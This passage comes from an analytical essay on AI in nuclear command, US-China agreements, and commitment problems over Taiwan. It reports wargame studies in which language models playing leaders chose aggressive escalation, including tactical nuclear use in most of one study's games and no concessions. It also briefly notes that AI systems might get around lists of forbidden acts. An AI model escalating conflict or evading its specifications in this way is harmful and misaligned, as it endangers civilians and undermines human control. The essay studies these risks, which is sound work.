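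The Pentagon's plans suggest how the understanding might work in practice. It is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes. According to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), a memo dated November 30, ten days after Bessent's interview, sets a target of October 1, 2027 for the command to begin operating. This is consistent with what Bessent described, because a January 2023 Pentagon directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and officers can meet that standard by choosing the area, time and type of target in advance. But drones near Taiwan would have to cope with jamming that cut them off from their operators, so the new command will want drones that can finish an attack alone.

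Missile defence poses a harder problem for the wider version, which would put a human into every decision that AI makes. In the Brookings collection, Michael O'Hanlon expects that a Chinese barrage against Taiwan, Okinawa or Guam could be at least ten times the size of Iran's 2024 attack on Israel. He thinks human battle managers could not assign interceptors to hundreds or thousands of incoming objects. If he is right, neither military could follow the wider version during a war, and only the version about major actions could remain in force.

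### What happens when language models play the crisis

The Lima statement does not restrict AI advice to leaders, which is where a general-purpose chatbot could most easily come into use in nuclear command. An overworked staff officer might ask one to summarise the options or predict Beijing's reaction. Two studies provide some evidence of how such models behave in a crisis.

Max Lamparth and colleagues ran a wargame with 214 national security experts for *Human vs. Machine* (2024). Small teams advised an American president in a fictional crisis with China in the Taiwan Strait, choosing from a list of military and diplomatic actions. The researchers then had OpenAI's models of the time simulate similar teams. The models' choices matched much of the experts' general approach, but differed on particular actions and could be more aggressive. They also varied with the model used and with whether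 it first simulated a discussion among the players.

The simulated discussions were of poor quality and showed what the researchers called "farcical harmony". Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices. A president who consulted a simulated council of this kind would hear less disagreement than the council appeared to offer. The models are now long out of date, so the study is more useful for its design than for its results.

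In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes the action that occurred was more severe than the one the model had chosen, and its opponent could not tell whether the escalation was accidental.

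In 95% of the 21 games Payne ran, at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, meaning one intended for the battlefield rather than an enemy's cities. Deliberate all-out nuclear attacks were rare. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and no model surrendered or made a concession, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when the scenario set a deadline. This result seems the most relevant to nuclear command, where a warning of incoming missiles creates a deadline of minutes.

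Neither experiment shows what real commanders would do. The experts in the first study knew nobody would die, and presidents have political worries and fears that a wargame can't reproduce. Payne's games had no real populations at stake, and he wrote the scenarios and the list of available actions. He ran only 21 games, and different instructions might have produced a different rate of nuclear use. Newer models have since replaced the three he tested.

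Both studies also put the model in the place of a leader or a whole team. Armed forces are much more likely to use one as an assistant, with an officer reading its output. To test that use, researchers would have to compare the decisions of teams of officers with and without an AI adviser, under the same time limit. The existing results are weak evidence that the model would start a war, but they are a good reason to run such a trial before putting one in a command post.

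### Would the pledge change anything?

Critics' first objection is that the pledge would be hard to verify. Missile silos can be counted in satellite images, but those images don't show whether a person or a program wrote the assessment on a commander's screen. Neither military would let inspectors read the code, because they would also learn how to fool it. Even if inspectors found nothing wrong, an update could change the program the next day.

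*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works and reports that one of the main differences sceptics of the analogy raise is that AI is digital and hard to detect. It also summarises Jeffrey Ding's research on American cooperation with Moscow and Beijing over nuclear safety. Ding found that governments need more trust to share more complex safety technologies, because each government risks exposing sensitive information. Warning software is complex and highly sensitive, and Washington and Beijing have little trust in each other.

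Even without inspections, it may help for each side to explain at a closed meeting who has to confirm a warning, and from how many independent sensors, before it reaches the leader. Neither could prove that it would follow the procedure in a war, but a false description would risk exposure by the other side's intelligence services.

Critics can also say that neither Trump nor Xi wants to hand his greatest power to a machine, so pledging not to do it sacrifices nothing and reveals little about their intentions. This is mostly right, though a few people have wanted something close to it. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could let a small crew in a bunker order a nuclear launch if an attack had killed the leadership. In 2019 two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed that the United States consider an automated system based on AI. The Chinese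 government might also want such a system if it expected American missiles to hit its command bunkers during a war over Taiwan. Keeping the pledge would then require a real sacrifice, but Beijing would also be most tempted to break it.

R. David Edelman, a former White House technology adviser, defends the pledge on different grounds. Writing for Brookings, he recalls that about five years earlier serious defence officials in both capitals had been nearly convinced that the other side was putting AI on or very near "the button", even though everyone knew the AI of the time was unreliable. Such a belief is dangerous even if false. If American planners thought a computer would launch China's missiles automatically, they would have a reason to destroy it early in a war. Chinese planners who learned of this would have a reason to act first.

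Even an unverifiable denial might lower such suspicions a little. It would probably do less for officials who already believed their rival was hiding something, and Edelman gives no evidence that the suspicion has faded since Lima. He is more persuasive on how the two governments reached the agreement. Non-governmental experts from both countries kept talking through Democratic and Republican administrations, when there was almost no official contact, and diplomats later turned the result into a sentence both presidents could accept. Edelman thinks others could repeat this method for quantum computing or synthetic biology, and he takes the statement as a small sign that Beijing had become less reluctant to discuss its nuclear posture.

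If Lima was meant to prepare for harder talks, it has led to little in two years. On the same day that Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, they and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but the full text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI. The dialogue has no date, venue or agenda, as Croucher pointed out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026). China has consistently refused three-way negotiations on reducing nuclear arsenals because its own is much smaller, according to Reuters. Trump also rejected global regulation of AI at the time of the summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He could still accept a narrow agreement between two militaries, since that would not amount to global regulation.

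A further criticism is that limits on AI in nuclear command would have little effect on whether a war over Taiwan begins. Beijing would base a decision to attack on its view of Taiwan's future, American resolve and its own forces, and the wording of a warning procedure would matter little. One argument is that making escalation less likely could even encourage an attack. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox, in which two nuclear powers that feel safer from nuclear war may feel freer to fight a conventional one. The effect is probably small here, because the limits would mainly prevent mistakes and an American president could still threaten deliberate escalation.

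The limits should therefore be judged by their effect once a war has started, and by that standard the Lima sentence covers the wrong step. The two governments could improve it without giving up any useful technology by agreeing that an officer must confirm any warning of nuclear attack using at least two independent kinds of sensor, and that software may not label an attack as confirmed. They could also promise not to attack each other's early-warning satellites. Each would give up a real military advantage, and each could see during a war whether the other had kept the promise.

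Trump and Xi could easily start in Miami in mid-December. Both governments used the same words in their own accounts of the Lima meeting. If Beijing's account of the Miami meeting includes a sentence about human control of military decisions, Bessent's understanding will have at least as much standing as Biden's had.

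## Can a promise about Taiwan hold if AI shifts the balance of power?

If AI makes the United States much stronger, a future president could ignore any assurance about Taiwan that an earlier one gave, and China might by then be too weak to respond. If Beijing expected this, it might prefer to fight while its chances were still good. Better wording cannot solve this problem, which remains even if Beijing believes that the officials giving the assurance are sincere. This makes it the hardest objection for advocates of reassurance to answer.

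### Why sincerity is not enough

*Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), is the best-known statement of the problem. War destroys lives and wealth, so in principle there is always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. But no authority above states can enforce one. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to demand better terms later, so its declining rival may attack early. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once the other side is stronger, even if it does not expect to be attacked.

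Fearon illustrates this with 1914. German leaders feared that Russia's growing army would let it push harder in the Balkans, which threatened the stability of their ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint to avoid a war. Fearon thinks such a deal was not worth proposing because it was so obviously unenforceable. A stronger Russia would have had every reason to press its advantage, whatever its leaders had intended in 1914. He claims that this fear made Berlin much more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the First World War by itself.

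Beijing would worry about a decade in which Washington could recognise Taiwan, sign a defence treaty with it and base troops there, while China could only protest. Costly signals do not remove this worry, because they help a government that is unsure what its rival wants. In Fearon's model, the two sides understand each other's motives perfectly and can still end up at war.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism behind several seemingly different kinds of war. Fighting breaks out if power shifts in a single period by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains to be shared after each side gets as much as it could win by force. A slow shift is less dangerous because the rising state can compensate its rival along the way.

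### A worked example

Suppose control over Taiwan's future is worth 1 a year to China, and China values each year at 0.9 times the year before. Permanent control is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose also that China has a 60% chance of winning a war now, and that the war would do lasting damage equal to 0.15 a year. Fighting now is then worth (0.60 − 0.15)/0.1 = 4.5.

Now suppose AI will reduce China's chance of winning a war from next year on. Until then, the most Washington can offer is the whole stake for one year, which is worth 1. After that, a stronger United States has to concede only enough to stop China from fighting, which is no more than a war would then be worth to China. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (later chance − 0.15)/0.1. If the chance falls to 55%, this comes to 4.6, and China waits. If it falls to 30%, waiting is worth at most 2.35, and China fights. Washington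 cannot prevent this with a larger concession now, because it has already offered the whole stake for the year.

This calculation assumes that the stronger United States will demand as much as it can get, but it could be more generous. If Washington would also lose 0.15 a year from war, it might keep only what it could have gained by fighting and leave the rest to China.

| China's later chance of winning | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting if Washington later concedes the minimum | Value of waiting if Washington later keeps only what it could win by force |
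|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 4.5 | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 2.35 | 5.05 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 1.45 | 4.15 |

If China's chance of winning a war falls only slightly, it can wait without trusting anyone. If the chance falls to 30%, China will wait only if it trusts a stronger United States to give more than it has to, so an assurance could decide whether it waits. If the chance falls to 20%, even the generous offer is too small, and Washington could get more by fighting than by offering enough. Promises therefore matter most for shifts of intermediate size, which on these numbers leave China with a chance of winning between about 24% and 54%.

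The same total decline is less dangerous if it takes longer. If China's chance of winning a war fell from 60% to 30% by five points a year over six years, Washington could make waiting at least as attractive as fighting in every year, but it would have to concede most of the stake in the early years.

### What the example leaves out

Both governments in the example know exactly what AI will do, but in reality nobody does. Patell and Guest (2026) write in *Demonstrating Restraint* that America's rivals may doubt whether AI can produce a decisive strategic advantage at all, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to destroy them. Rivals might also expect any advantage to be temporary, and China has little reason to gamble on a war if it expects to catch up.

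Several researchers think doubts like these make a preventive war unlikely. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, argues that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out what would make such a war more or less likely. Patell and Guest place Burdette's work at the low end of the range of estimates.

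In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage is more worried. He points out that the nuclear powers took a long time to reach a fairly stable balance, while AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that feared this might assume the worst and act on incomplete information. His argument is compatible with the RAND essay's if Beijing is usually too uncertain to act but could quickly change its mind after a dramatic advance.

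Taiwan is also hard to divide. In the example, Washington can hand over the whole stake for a year, but nobody can do that with an island of 23 million people. If China's share under the status quo is worth 0.5 this year, waiting is worth only 4.1 even in the mild case, and a drop of five points is enough to make China fight. Powell argues that indivisibility is another commitment problem, because rivals who cannot split a prize could still find an arrangement they both prefer to war if they could trust each other to keep it. For Taiwan, that might mean postponing the question for a long time, but a growing American lead would make Beijing distrust a postponement.

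Taiwan is also a source of power. Fearon describes how Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939, largely because it feared Stalin would use them to press for more, and the refusal led to war. TSMC's factories pose a similar difficulty, because conceding control over them would weaken Washington's position in AI. Halting production there would also slow the American advance, which is the motive for an early attack in The Cairo Review's scenario.

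Nuclear weapons make early war much more costly than the 0.15 in the example, and they limit how weak China can become. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon has argued that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent so well that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If he is right, AI will not put China's survival at America's mercy. But a secure deterrent does much less to protect China's claim to Taiwan. Beijing could not credibly threaten nuclear war over an American embassy in Taipei, and better American drones and missile defences could ruin its chances of a successful invasion without affecting its nuclear forces.

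### Proposals to change the shift itself

Most of the reassurance measures are meant to change what Beijing believes, not how much stronger the United States becomes. Export controls widen the gap in power, and easing them would narrow it. Fearon notes that a rising state can have a reason to give away some of the sources of its new strength, and that European powers once did something similar when they let rivals gain territory in compensation. However, chips would also strengthen China's army, and the rules have been reversed so often that Beijing could not count on the supply. A promise not to attack early-warning satellites would help slightly by protecting the deterrent that limits China's decline.

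Rendall and colleagues, in their October 2026 paper on the "triple risk" of an AI race, give broader reasons for limiting the shift. China could win the race, the race could cause a war, and whichever country won could lose control of its own systems, because developers under pressure would have less time and money for safety. They see reasons to doubt that the race would cause a war, since politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and a strike on a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely dangerous. But they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and think a rival might also accept such a risk if it could see that the other side's AI was rapidly improving itself.

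They also expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, but they discuss this only briefly and mention little beyond the island's chips and rising tension. Fearon's model explains the risk more precisely, though it also shows that the effect depends on how large and fast a shift Beijing expects.

**Sharing the benefits.** *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests that benefit sharing might help countries move from threatening each other's AI projects to a verified agreement. In the example, if China's chance is about to fall to 30%, Washington could keep the peace by giving China benefits worth about 0.24 a year, starting next year. New medicines or cheap access to American models might be worth that much. But a stronger United States could cut them off as easily as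 it could break a promise about Taiwan. Benefits that China could keep, such as published research or power plants on its own soil, would be more convincing, though some would add to its military strength.

Brundage recommends making frontier AI projects more open through reciprocal visits to research facilities, advance notice of major model releases, and independent audits. Inspectors could begin with computing power, since large data centres are visible and use a lot of electricity. But a government could know where the chips are without knowing what they are computing or how efficient the developer's methods have become. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers joint research on verification suitable for rivals. It cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft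 photograph their territory with agreed sensors.

Inspections would calm Beijing if it overestimates the American lead in AI. If the lead were enormous, they would confirm Beijing's fears and remove the uncertainty that might otherwise hold it back. Washington would therefore do better to agree on inspections while the two countries are close in AI capability than to begin them after a breakthrough.

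**Limits on pace.** Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the legal and technical means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI development, and eventually to use it for an international halt. Their main concern is human extinction, but a halt would also stop the shift in power. Enforcement would depend largely on control of specialised chips. Rendall and colleagues doubt that such enforcement could last, because better algorithms will probably let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. China would also have to accept a limit that froze it in second place, unless the terms let it catch up first.

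Some opponents of the proposal do not expect a sudden shift. *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, expects the competition to last for decades, and argues that the United States should "run faster" without regulation that exaggerates the risks. If Williams is right about the technology, the race he prefers is less likely to provoke a preventive war, because Beijing would have many years to respond. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) would not change the pace of AI development, but would make the United States more resilient to whatever AI brings. China could do the same, and if its defences held up well, its chances in a war would fall less. Washington would have to tolerate some of that resilience to make China less afraid.

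Rendall and colleagues put more hope in joint safety research, which they think might succeed even if other initiatives fail, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing AI safety methods now would show some goodwill and might prevent a disaster, but it would barely change the larger drop in the example.

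### A pledge not to use the lead

Patell and Guest examine a pledge that accepts an American lead in AI but restricts its use. The United States would promise not to threaten the survival of other countries, even if AI gave it the power to do so. It could keep this promise and still help Taiwan become independent. To cover Taiwan, the United States would have to promise not to use a lead in AI to change the island's status, and name the acts this rules out, such as recognition, a new defence treaty and permanent bases.

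Patell and Guest acknowledge that ordinary signals would achieve little if the United States were certain to gain overwhelming power. Washington could spend a large sum to show its restraint, but an aggressive government would do the same and break its word later, because it would have even more to gain from preventing an early attack. A sum that seems enormous today might also be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer. Officials who sincerely want restraint now might change their minds or lose office once dominance was within reach.

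One possible remedy is to write respect for sovereignty into the specifications that tell American AI systems how to behave. Taiwan makes this difficult because Beijing would say that a system respecting China's sovereignty must refuse to help arm the island, Taipei would say the opposite, and the United States takes no position on who is right. A developer could avoid the question by listing forbidden acts, but its systems might still find ways around the list, and China could not easily check which version the Pentagon was running.

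A more forceful idea is to put American property at risk by housing many of the United States' AI chips in a country over which it has little control and using them remotely. If Washington broke the pledge, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This would suit a pledge about Taiwan better than one about weapons, because a breach such as sending an American ambassador to Taipei would be obvious to everyone. But the two governments would have to agree on a host and on who judges a violation, and a United States with overwhelming power might take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today, and are not sure that it should.

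### What American law can bind

Powell cites the fact that one Congress cannot bind another as an example of a domestic commitment problem. A law can make an American promise about Taiwan slower to break, but a later Congress can repeal it.

| Form of promise | Who must agree | How a later government could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement or communiqué | The president | A new president drops or contradicts it |
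| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the Senate | The president withdraws, or Congress passes a conflicting law |
| Statute | Both houses and the president, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | A later Congress repeals or amends it |

When President Jimmy Carter announced that he would end the American defence treaty with Taiwan, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued him for acting without the Senate's consent. In December 1979 the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case without deciding whether he could end the treaty alone, and the treaty lapsed. Beijing welcomed the result, but the precedent would also let a future president leave a treaty with China. Congress has tried to prevent such a withdrawal from one alliance, NATO. A law passed in December 2023 bars presidents from leaving it without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or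 an act of Congress, although a president could dispute that the law binds him.

The Taiwan Relations Act, a statute, has lasted better. It has been in force for 47 years, partly because repealing it would require both houses and the president. But the Constitution limits what a law meant to reassure Beijing could do. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court held that only the president can decide which foreign governments the United States recognises, so Congress probably could not forbid a future president to recognise Taiwan. It could refuse to fund an embassy or a base, but a later Congress could provide the money. Congress is also unlikely to want such a law, given its nearly unanimous votes in Taiwan's favour in the 1990s.

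Congress could restrict the use of force more easily. Patell and Guest suggest a law requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, and they show that it would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involve members of the armed forces and last more than a week, so it might not have covered a strike by AI-controlled weapons, which could involve no soldiers and end within hours. Presidents have also argued that limited air strikes, such as those on Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018, do not need approval from Congress.

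The communiqués on Taiwan have less legal force than any of this, but every president since 1972 has kept them. Breaking them would have damaged relations with a powerful China. That incentive depends on the balance of power, so it would be weakest if AI shifted the balance toward the United States, as Beijing fears.

### Too weak without a slower race?

Supporters of a halt can argue that Washington should limit its AI programme first and consider assurances later. If the shift in power is large and certain, Beijing would have to trust future American presidents to keep a promise about Taiwan. Barnett and Scher accordingly rate the risk of war as high if the United States races for control of AI, and low under an agreed halt.

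Patell and Guest reply that certain American dominance is the most demanding case, and that a rival with realistic doubts about it needs less reassurance. The example partly supports them. Suppose China's chance will either stay at 60% or fall to 30%, and that after a fall Washington will either concede the minimum or make the generous offer. China waits as long as the probability that AI causes the fall, multiplied by the probability that Washington then concedes only the minimum, is below about 20%. If China thinks the fall is certain, it must be at least 80% sure that Washington will be generous, but if it thinks the fall is only 50% likely, being 60% sure is enough. If it puts the probability of a fall below 20%, it does not need to trust Washington at all.

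That limit depends heavily on how much China is conceded in the first year. If it gets only half the stake that year, as it might under the status quo, the limit drops to about 2%. A more damaging war would raise it again. Nobody can measure these quantities for Beijing, so the example cannot show that assurances would be enough. But it suggests that slowing the race and reassuring China support each other, because a promise has to offset less when the shift in power is smaller or less likely.

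A pledge also does not have to be permanent. Patell and Guest point out that restraint needs to hold only until the strategic situation changes, for example because China has caught up. Washington could promise not to alter Taiwan's status for ten years and pair the promise with notice of major AI projects and regular visits to them. A later president could still break the promise, but Beijing would probably learn of a dangerous lead sooner and would have to trust Washington for only ten years.
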